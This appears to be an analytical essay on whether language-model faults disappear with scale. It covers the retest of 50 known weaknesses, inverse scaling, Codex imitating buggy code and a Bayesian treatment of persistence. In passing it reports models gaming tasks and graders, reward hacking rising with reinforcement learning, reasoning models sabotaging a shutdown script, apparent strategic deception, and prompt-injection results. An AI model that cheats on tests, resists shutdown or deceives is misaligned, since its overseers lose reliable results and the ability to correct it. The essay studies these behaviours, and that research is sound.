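Neither Branwen nor Sutskever forecast how often models would game their instructions, so it would be unfair to judge either on this question. The two forms of the argument from understanding and the three general claims about scale are specific enough to judge. Pan and colleagues made the opposite prediction, expecting reward hacking to become "more pronounced in the future in the absence of countermeasures".

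| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A model that understands an instruction will follow its intention | Missed |
| Understanding makes it easier to teach a model to comply | Held in part |
| Same-recipe: larger models will stop gaming instructions | Missed, on limited evidence |
| Next-generation: gaming will fade as models become more capable | Missed as a general rule |
| Eventual-fix: somebody will find a remedy | Held in part |
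| Pan and colleagues: gaming will grow without countermeasures | Held in part |

The first prediction fails because capable models have cheated on tasks they could do honestly, and some produced text describing both the task and the shortcut. The second prediction has more support. In the study of eight settings, gaming fell substantially when the instructions explicitly forbade the exploit or let the model stop if it couldn't finish. Such instructions work only if the model can connect a general prohibition with a specific case. Claude Opus 4.5's record on Thaman's standard tasks also shows that a highly capable model can cheat very little.

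Few studies have directly tested whether a larger model trained with the same recipe games its instructions less. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, a language model five times the size of another exploited its reward model about as much as the smaller one did. In more than half of Pan and colleagues' cases, larger agents scored lower on the true reward. Neither experiment used a model close in size to today's leading ones.

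Anthropic's reasoning models fit the next-generation claim, at least on the fixed problems in *EvilGenie*, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a counterexample. Customers can't assume that a new model with higher scores will take fewer shortcuts, and cheating may have inflated those scores.

Pan and colleagues' prediction is hard to test in full because developers did take countermeasures. Cheating has increased where training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which fits their reasoning. But they expected larger models to be the main danger, and the cheating rate rose 23-fold between the two DeepSeek models, which are the same size.

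The best evidence for an eventual fix comes from changing the tests. When Thaman restricted access to files, checked intermediate steps and protected the grading code, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks completed barely changed. These measures block shortcuts without changing the model's tendency to look for them. Thaman expects them to become less effective as models find subtler exploits, unless test designers keep improving them.

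## Which weaknesses did models outgrow, and what did the doubters get wrong?

Language models have outgrown nearly half of the 50 well-known weaknesses that two Stanford researchers retested in 2026, and most of the others have become milder. This is strong evidence for the optimists, although the retest compared newer models with older ones, not larger with smaller. The doubters usually predicted correctly that a fault would still be around, but they were usually wrong to say that models could never learn to do something.

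### Fifty findings, tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models from eight developers. The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, and the models from July 2024 to September 2026. The topics include reasoning, long documents, jailbreaks, cultural bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

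For each finding, the researchers fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They then compared the effect on that line at the end of September 2026 with the one in the original paper:

$$e = \frac{\text{effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

A value of 1 means the weakness is as strong as ever, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" if $e$ is 0.2 or less.

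| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; missing facts in the middle of long documents; inventing references; dropping a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinating in niche subjects; inventing names of software packages; falling for jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring its own text when judging; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

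The expired findings lasted about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The finding that models overcomplicate simple mathematics lasted about six weeks, while the finding that they disproportionately often describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

Models became more prone to giving something extra praise when the user has said they like it, but sycophancy did not grow across the board, contrary to some headlines. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold.

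The most striking change is the drop in invented references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and rarely got a fake reference, though some other models still produced them. Turner (2026), in a commentary on *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the leading models' rate of fake references as at or close to zero.

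Meanwhile, fake references in published research have become more common. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in the first weeks of 2026 (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone, based on an audit that also covered arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review.

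These audits are consistent with the retest. If the share of fake references fell from 50% to 5% while people asked for twenty times as many references, the number of fakes would double. Papers also take months to appear, and Topaz points out that many authors don't use the newest models.

### What base rate the retest supports

If the 50 findings were a random sample of published weaknesses, the 95% confidence interval for the share that expired would run from about 31% to 58%. The interval for the share that expired or weakened, which was 78%, would run from about 65% to 87%.

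But Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which developers are likely to know about. Once "How many r's are in *strawberry*?" became a well-known joke, any developer could add letter counting to its training. Weaknesses that few people have heard of may last longer. Researchers also tend to publish striking results, so a repeat test may find a smaller effect even if the models haven't changed. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should reduce this problem.

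The average of 16 months covers only weaknesses that have expired, so it is easy to misread. Suppose two of five weaknesses expire after 12 and 20 months, and the other three are still there after 30. The average for the expired ones is 16 months, but most have lasted at least 30.

A finding labeled expired may also still hold for a particular model, since that label depends on the trend across all 20 models. The study has not been peer-reviewed.

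With these reservations, a well-known weakness has had a 44% chance of almost disappearing within a few years, and roughly a 75% chance of at least becoming much milder. These base rates apply to the next-generation and eventual-fix claims, but not to the same-recipe claim. Jailbreaks and hallucination in niche subjects only became milder, so 44% would be too high for forecasts that either would almost disappear.

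### Tasks that got worse with size

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Entrants submitted sets of at least 300 questions and showed how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. The organisers then tested other model families on the questions, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting GPT-3's quirks.

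The contest attracted 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, but none qualified for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. Many of the tasks didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter outside a test. People found them easy, and human checkers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes, illustrated here by one task each.

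| Suspected cause | Task | Typical mistake of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | End the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | "Fonder" |
| Imitation of human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
| An easier task resembles the real one | A beagle is not a type of: dog or pigeon? | "Dog" |
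| Examples in the prompt suggest the wrong rule | Decide whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won | Judging the bet by its outcome |

Training models to follow instructions didn't always help. When asked to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistakes, larger models tended to correct the mistakes. This tendency was stronger in some models post-trained with human feedback or on highly rated examples.

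Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested PaLM, a family of Google models, on the eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one.

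The recovery was often modest. On several tasks the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, so McKenzie and colleagues object to calling some of these results a reversal. GPT-4 improved more on some tasks, such as the betting questions, where accuracy had fallen from one GPT model to the next and then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. But on the altered quotations, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

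Better prompts also helped. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks, and the largest model improved on all four. By the definition in OpenAI's Codex paper, a model that does a task with a better prompt was already capable of it. So some failures that looked like a growing inability were partly failures to recognise which task the user meant.

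### What a reversal does to a trend

Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation for the U-shape, though they did not test it. Many of the tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor task and gets the answer wrong, while a large one does the real task.

A simple calculation shows how this could work on questions with two possible answers. Let $t$ be the chance that a model does the real task, and $d$ the chance that it does the distractor if it doesn't do the real one. Otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is

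$$A = t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)(1-d)$$

| Invented model | $t$ | $d$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.95 | 90% |

Each larger model is better at the real task, yet the score falls by 31 points before it recovers. A sceptic who had tested only the first two models would have concluded that scaling made performance worse.

Optimists can make the same mistake in the other direction. In the contest's prompt injection task, a model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. The smallest models couldn't do this. Somewhat larger ones could, but beyond about $10^{21}$ training operations the results got worse, because the models had become good enough at following instructions to follow the planted ones. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) points to a similar case in the beagle task, where the performance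 of two model families held steady or improved up to about 7 billion parameters and then declined.

A trend in small models is therefore weak evidence about much larger ones unless there is also a reason for the trend to continue. The distractor explanation is a reason to expect recovery, since a model that keeps improving should eventually manage the real task. McKenzie and colleagues found it harder to predict the outcome when models imitate human errors or rely on memorised text, because further training might strengthen those tendencies.

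They also thought prompt injection was likely to keep getting worse with size unless developers trained models to separate instructions from other text. Queen and Zou found that prompt injection was among the weaknesses that had become milder by 2026.

Larger models can still do worse on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a set of questions on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%, across the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The set included only questions that had shown inverse scaling, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common such questions are.

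### What the outgrown weaknesses have in common

Queen and Zou describe the weaknesses that models outgrew as mostly capability failures, and those that persisted or grew as mostly matters of preference and judgement. This fits the distinction between capability and alignment failures. Nothing rewards a model for miscounting letters, so almost any improvement in training helps, but users may reward flattery. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a study in *Science* found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred the more affirming models.

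The pattern has exceptions on both sides. Some models gave a right answer and then dropped it when the user objected. This looks like an alignment failure, because the model had the knowledge it needed, yet it is one of the weaknesses that models outgrew. One difference from flattery is that developers can check a sum and reward a model for sticking to the correct answer, whereas they have no objective way to check how much praise a poem deserves.

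Some plain capability failures have hardly changed. *LatentMD* (2026) tested a formatting mistake in Markdown, a notation that marks the start and end of a code block with three backticks. If a document contains a code block and a model wraps the whole document in another, the inner marks can close the outer block too early. Nine models made this mistake 95.5% of the time when told to wrap their output, and six of seven newer models made it between 96% and 99.7% of the time. On more natural requests, the newer models failed no more than 17% of the time, so developers may have had little reason to work on it.

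Models also still perform worse when a user spreads a task over several messages. Philippe Laban and his colleagues found that this drop had shrunk only from 39% to 33% in models from GPT-5 onwards, The Decoder reports in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The drop shrank more in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Sometimes models become more capable but still have a different fault. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models engineering problems altered to have no valid solution, such as finding the bending force left in a beam after a load that would have made it collapse. In both of its main comparisons, the newer model rejected more of these problems in all five designs. But models could notice the flaw and still report a solution, and more engineering knowledge alone would not fix that.

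The weaknesses that disappeared fastest therefore seem to be those where answers could be checked and developers had some reason to check them. This pattern was identified after the fact in a small sample, but it explains the exceptions better than capability alone does.

### Claims that models could never do something

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns to imitate the messages between two islanders, and takes the place of one of them. They wrote that the octopus would fail if the other islander was attacked by a bear and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks.

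Current chatbots give usable advice on requests like the one about the bear. Such tests can't settle whether the chatbots understand, and Bender and Koller can also reply that today's models learn from images and human feedback as well as text. But they offered the bear as a case where a lack of understanding would show, and it no longer shows there.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He thought that no text explained this. As Leopold Aschenbrenner noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024), GPT-4 could reason about such things a year later. LeCun's example was itself in writing by then, but memorising it wouldn't explain correct answers about other objects and surfaces. His broader view that text alone can't teach a robot to handle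 the physical world is still open, since a model can answer questions about objects without having to move them.

In 2023 LeCun argued mathematically that errors compound in long answers, using the same arithmetic as the earlier example of false claims. If each token has probability $e$ of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

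The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, $e$ falls to one in 100,000, and the 10,000-token answer is right 90% of the time. Writing more can even make a model more accurate. When Wei and colleagues had PaLM models write out their reasoning before answering, those with at least 8 billion parameters improved on almost all the tasks. Later reasoning models still write one token at a time, often thousands before they answer. Errors do sometimes accumulate, as the results on long conversations show, but they have not been the barrier that LeCun described.

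### Claims that a fault would persist

Bender told the Associated Press in 2023, in the O'Brien article that also quoted Altman, that hallucination "isn't fixable" because the technology doesn't match the uses people propose for it. Her claim has held so far. Hallucination has declined, but counting that against her would be inconsistent with faulting the optimists because some remains. She also acknowledged that developers could make models right more often, and expected the remaining errors to be in obscure matters where readers would be less likely to notice them. The retest is consistent with this, since hallucination in niche subjects has outlasted many cruder mistakes.

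LeCun, too, was more accurate about whether hallucination would persist. In early 2023 he wrote that human feedback could reduce a model's hallucinations but not eliminate them, whereas Sutskever hoped it would eliminate them.

Gary Marcus has made more forecasts than either. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's blunders in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, GPT-3 has a man die after drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it. The blogger Scott Alexander later tried many of Marcus's old prompts on newer models, which got a good share of them right. Marcus replies to such results that developers can fix particular examples while the same kind of error turns up elsewhere. The retest partly supports both men, because some categories of error have almost disappeared while others have only become less common.

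His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is too vague to score. If the wall meant a limit on ability, models soon passed it, but if it meant a lack of reliability, much of the problem remains. That December, about three months before GPT-4 came out, he made more specific predictions. He said it would still hallucinate often and reason unreliably, and that programmers wouldn't be able to feed its output reliably into other software. The first two were clearly true of GPT-4. The third describes language models less well now. *LatentMD* found that all 16 models it tested produced valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, under every condition.

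| Doubter | Claim | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A text-trained system would fail the bear test | Never able | Missed |
| LeCun, 2022 | Even "GPT-5000" won't learn what happens when you push a table | Never able | Missed |
| LeCun, 2023 | Accumulating errors make long answers unreliable, beyond repair | Never able | Missed |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Unclear | Too vague to score |
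| Marcus, 2022 | AI in 2029 will still fail at most of five tasks, such as cooking in any kitchen | Not able by a date | Not yet due |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will hallucinate often and reason unreliably | Will persist | Held |
| LeCun, 2023 | Human feedback will reduce inventions but not end them | Will persist | Held so far |
| Bender, 2023 | Hallucination "isn't fixable" | Will persist | Held so far |
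| Marcus, 2024 | No robust solution to hallucination in 2024 | Will persist | Held |

All three claims that models would never be able to do something were wrong, while all four claims that a fault would persist have held. These are a few prominent forecasts, not a random sample. Claims that a fault will persist are also easier to get right, because one remaining error is almost enough to confirm them, while one successful system is enough to refute a claim that models will never do something. Even so, it wasn't obvious at the time that the faults would persist. The Metaculus forecasters, for example, long thought a fivefold improvement likely.

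Sceptics also go wrong by treating a result about one model as a result about all of them. Turner cites a study published in April 2026 which found that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain exam questions. The researchers tested only one AI system, ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They acknowledged this limitation, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would think it applied to current AI.

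## When can a failure be dismissed as mere weakness?

A failure can reasonably be dismissed as weakness if the model could not have done better and a stronger model could and would do better. The failure alone is not evidence that either condition holds. For example, a user would see the same bug whether the model was unable to write a correct program or was able to but copied the bug from the surrounding code.

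### The argument in four steps

People who expect the next model to outgrow a fault rarely spell out their reasoning. It seems to need four premises:

1. The model fails because it lacks some ability.
2. A stronger model will have that ability.
3. A model that has the ability will use it to do what its user wants.
4. The extra strength will not create new ways to fail.

If all four are true, the stronger model will not have the fault.

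Researchers can test whether a model lacks an ability, but people often skip the test because most failures look like incompetence. For example, a model that invents a birthday may have been able to say that it didn't know the date, even though the error looks like ignorance.

A stronger model will usually gain the missing ability. Nearly half of the 50 well-known weaknesses that Queen and Zou retested had almost disappeared. That pattern doesn't hold for facts that the training text doesn't mention.

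It is much less safe to assume that a model will use the abilities it has. DeepSeek V4 Pro guessed far more often than Gemini 4 Argon when it didn't know an answer, though the two models may have known about the same amount. Greater ability can also create new ways to fail. Some elaborate jailbreaks worked on larger models but not on smaller ones, which couldn't follow them.

A failure can begin as weakness and continue for another reason. Suppose a small model writes buggy code because it can't do any better. It would also imitate buggy code in its prompt, but nobody can tell, because its programs have bugs whatever the prompt contains. A larger model can write clean code but still writes bugs when its prompt contains them, so the imitation becomes visible. Someone could correctly blame the small model's bugs on weakness and still be wrong to predict that scale would eliminate them.

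### What Codex did with buggy code

OpenAI's researchers looked for this kind of imitation in their code-writing model Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* defines a model as misaligned if it can do what the user wants but doesn't. The researchers wanted to find cases of misalignment that would persist or get worse as models became more capable. They expected that a model trained to continue code in the style of its surroundings would add more bad code when the existing code was bad.

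Researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 programming problems, such as a single mistyped character or a count that was off by one. They then asked Codex models of different sizes to solve 158 problems. Before each problem, the prompt contained three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Each model's results after correct examples showed what it could do.

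Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Even with no examples, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of. The paper predicted that this misalignment would persist, and might get worse, with more data, parameters and training time.

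However, the gap grows partly because larger models solve more problems to begin with. Suppose a small model solves 10% of the problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 40% and 32%. Both lose a fifth of their successes, but the gap is 2 percentage points for the small model and 8 for the large one. The large model still has the fault, because it gives a user with buggy code worse programs than it could write.

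The researchers' formal definition requires that Codex can distinguish a user who wants clean code from one who doesn't. They did not test this directly, but assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the bugs had merely disrupted the model's performance, which would be a robustness failure, but thought this unlikely because the training data from the code-sharing site GitHub contained plenty of similar mistakes.

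*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug inside the program that the model had to finish. In one of its two tests, four models' success rates fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. The models did better, at 4–9%, when they started without the partial program. The drop looks like a larger version of the Codex result, though it may have a different cause. Codex could ignore the bugs because they were in other programs, whereas these models had to work around them. The paper suggests that the models overlooked small changes in the code or had seen few such workarounds in training, so at least part of the failure may have been a lack of ability.

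In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on one-line bugs from real Java projects. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the corrected one. Yet two measures based on the probabilities the models gave to each token consistently favoured the correction, so the models may have had information about the right line that their output didn't reflect. Another measure favoured the bug when the training data contained only the buggy version.

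*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two other models on adapting code to a new setting. In nearly 60% of the failures it sampled, the model had copied the faulty code unchanged. Larger and newer models generally produce fewer bugs, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025). But a drop in total bugs doesn't show whether models have stopped copying bugs from the code they are given.

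### Bringing out the missing ability

The most direct check is to try to make the model succeed, with a better prompt or a small amount of further training. If it then succeeds, it probably already had the ability.

A separate comprehension test can help show whether a model failed because it didn't understand the situation. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) gave eleven models new information that should have changed their responses, but many stuck to their original ones. Ten of the eleven scored 100% on a comprehension check, so misunderstanding can't explain their failures. The other, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 59%, and the paper attributes its failures to limited ability.

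A failed attempt to bring out an ability proves little, because an untried prompt might work. Success can also mislead if the extra training taught the model something new. The Codex paper's limit on extra training data helps, but pre-training uses so much text that even a small fraction of that amount could teach a new skill.

Whether a failure can be dismissed as weakness also depends on what counts as success. *Knowing When to Quit* found that in 3.4% of cases Qwen3-32B declined a question it could usually solve, and in 20% it answered one it usually couldn't. The 3.4% clearly show an ability left unused. The 20% are harder to classify. The model was too weak if success means giving the right answer. But if success means admitting ignorance, any model can produce the words, so the classification depends on whether this one had a usable signal that it didn't know.

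### Changing the size but not the training

If a fault shrinks steadily as models grow and their training stays the same, it is probably at least partly a weakness. Weakness is a less likely explanation if the fault stays the same or grows. But few model families allow a clean comparison. For example, the StarCoder2 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on code in 17 programming languages, while the 15-billion-parameter model was trained on code in more than 600. A difference in how they handle bugs could come from their training data, their size or both.

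A failure that doesn't shrink as models grow may still be mere weakness if all the models tested are too small to overcome it. On several of the inverse scaling tasks, performance fell as models grew, then recovered in a much larger model.

An improvement can also be misleading. In the invented example above, the success rate after buggy examples rose from 8% in the smaller model to 32% in the larger one. Someone who measured only that rate would think scale was fixing the fault, but both models lost the same share of their successes to the buggy examples.

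### Changing the training but not the ability

If two models are equally capable but only one fails, a difference in ability can't be the reason. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero come close to this case, since they share a size and pre-training but differed 23-fold in how often they cheated. It is hard, though, to make sure that two models are equally capable.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used the same three capability tests for every fault, model and method it studied, including 300 general knowledge questions and 200 mathematics problems. It also used a separate test of each fault, which the methods had not been tuned on, to see whether improvements carried over to new cases. Capability tests of this size can miss a small loss of ability, because a score of 80% on 300 questions has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way.

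Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on a narrow set of examples contradicted themselves much more than ordinary models did. Some also became worse at school mathematics. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the problems, but a version trained on insecure code solved 78% and one trained on reward hacking solved 74%. Their contradictions may therefore come partly from a general loss of ability.

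A third version, called Wolf, was trained on harmless-looking statements that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It solved 95% of the problems, so a loss of mathematical ability can't explain its contradictions.

Models with equal scores in mathematics may still differ in other abilities, such as recognising a request for burglary instructions inside a story. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that tests of behaviour are similarly limited, because they can show how often a model misbehaves under the conditions tested, but not what it does under other conditions.

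### How much persistence should count

An illustrative calculation shows how much someone should learn from a fault that survives a large increase in scale. All the probabilities are invented. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that the fault is a capability failure, and gives the remaining 30% to an alignment failure. A capability failure has a 20% chance of persisting after the scale-up, and an alignment failure has an 80% chance. If the fault does persist, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a capability failure:

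$$P(\text{capability} \mid \text{persists}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 37\%$$

Out of a hundred such faults, 70 would be capability failures, and 14 of those would persist. The other 30 would be alignment failures, and 24 of those would persist. Only 14 of the 38 persistent faults, or 37%, would therefore be capability failures. If the fault had disappeared instead, the observer's confidence that it was a capability failure should have risen from 70% to about 90%.

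The result depends on how much more likely an alignment failure is to persist than a capability failure. The table keeps the 70% starting point and varies the other two numbers.

| Invented case | Chance of persisting: capability failure | Chance of persisting: alignment failure | New probability of capability failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large scale-up, same training | 20% | 80% | 37% |
| New product, training changed too | 30% | 50% | 58% |
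| The missing ability is very hard to gain | 70% | 90% | 64% |
| Persistence equally likely either way | 80% | 80% | 70% |

If failures caused by weakness and failures caused by misalignment both commonly persist as models scale, persistence is little or no evidence of which kind a failure is. Ignorance of rare facts, for example, can survive a large scale-up even though it is a real lack of knowledge. A failure's disappearance is also weaker evidence that it was mere weakness when it occurs in a new product rather than after a pure scale-up, because the developer may have trained an alignment failure away.

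A second scale-up shouldn't automatically count as much as the first. If the 20% and 80% chances stayed the same, a fault that persisted again would have only a 13% probability of being a capability failure. But a capability failure that has already survived one scale-up is probably unusually stubborn, so its chance of surviving the next is higher than 20%.

### The failures people remember

Those who dismiss new faults can point out that models have outgrown many old ones, which is a good reason to start with a high probability that a new fault is mere weakness, perhaps even the 70% in the example. They can also object that hallucination, jailbreaks and specification gaming are only three types of failure, and that people still discuss them partly because they have lasted, while faults that vanished within weeks get much less attention.

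The hundred invented faults show how strong this objection is. Only 30% of them were alignment failures, but anyone who looked just at the 38 survivors would put the share at 63%. We therefore can't judge from three famous survivors how likely the next fault is to last. A broader sample, such as Queen and Zou's, is a better guide, although its faults were also well known.

But the objection doesn't make the faults that lasted any easier to dismiss. A fault picked from the 38 still has only a 37% chance of being a capability failure, even if whoever picked it was looking for faults that had lasted.

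### Two causes at once

The calculation treats the two explanations as alternatives, but a single failure can have both causes. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. More knowledge would remove 60 of them and better training in abstention would remove 80, with 45 counted in both figures. Because of this overlap, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the errors comes from weakness. A developer can still ask what each remedy would achieve. Scaling up would leave 40 wrong answers even if it supplied all the extra knowledge, and training in abstention would remove 35 of those.

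### Do capable models just fail at random?

Another reply is that the errors of capable models may be accidents with no consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by giving models the same task many times. They divided the errors into bias, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong result, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts:

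$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

A score of 0 means all of a model's errors are consistent, and 1 means they are all inconsistent. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, software repair and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

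Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because models reason longer on hard questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

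Critics disputed both results. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objected that the abstract stressed the exceptions, since coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. Hägele and colleagues replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, but accepted that some of their wording had gone too far. Their revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The finding about longer reasoning may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one.

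Graham and colleagues found a problem with how people might interpret the measure. Let $g$ be the share of attempts that give the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and $m$ the share that give the model's most common answer. When each attempt gives a single answer, the question's error-incoherence is approximately

$$\frac{1-m}{1-g}$$

If a model is right in eight attempts out of nine, its most common answer is the right one, so $m$ and $g$ are equal and the score is 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, the score is 0.125. A model can therefore become more consistent and still score higher, as in this invented test of 100 questions.

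| Invented model | Same wrong answer every time | Usually right | Errors per 100 attempts | Attempts that differ from the usual answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 questions | 50 questions, 80% of the time | 60 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Large | 10 questions | 90 questions, 90% of the time | 19 | 9 | 0.47 |

The large model makes fewer errors and changes its answer slightly less often, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures of inconsistency to the original data, and all of them fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families, even on hard questions. So higher error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model behaves less consistently overall. Hägele and colleagues did say that their measure describes the makeup of errors, not their number.

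The measure also doesn't separate weakness from misalignment. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. RobertM pointed out that the smallest models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else. Inconsistent errors are just as ambiguous, because if a model cheats on a task in one attempt out of eight, the cheating counts as variance even if training taught it the shortcut.

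Inconsistent errors can even be evidence against weakness, because a model that is right in eight attempts out of nine evidently has the ability. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, without a stronger model. Hägele and colleagues think scale alone is unlikely to make errors consistent. They believe their tasks had well-specified goals, but they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. This is a reason to take specification gaming more seriously.

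### Persistence without intent

A fault that persists as models scale may be an alignment failure, but that doesn't show the model intends anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that a symptom alone doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Reliable cheating could come from a rewarded habit, a misunderstood instruction or something more like a goal.

Graham and colleagues describe a case in which reasoning models were probably not trying to preserve themselves, although they appeared to be. Researchers asked the models to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down, and the models often sabotaged the shutdown script. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the work. The original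 instructions were ambiguous, so the sabotage is poor evidence of a stable wish to survive.

Uuk and colleagues found several independent demonstrations of apparent strategic deception by AI systems, but it remains unclear whether the systems were deceiving in pursuit of a goal or pattern matching in response to artificial prompts. They add that weak evidence is a reason to investigate the risk rather than dismiss it.

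Even a model that seems to have adopted a sinister identity may not have a stable one. When Graham and colleagues asked Wolf "Who are you?", it often gave answers such as "The chancellor of Germany", but it was equally likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" Its training seems to have made it bring up Hitler in many contexts without giving it a consistent character whose intentions anyone could study.
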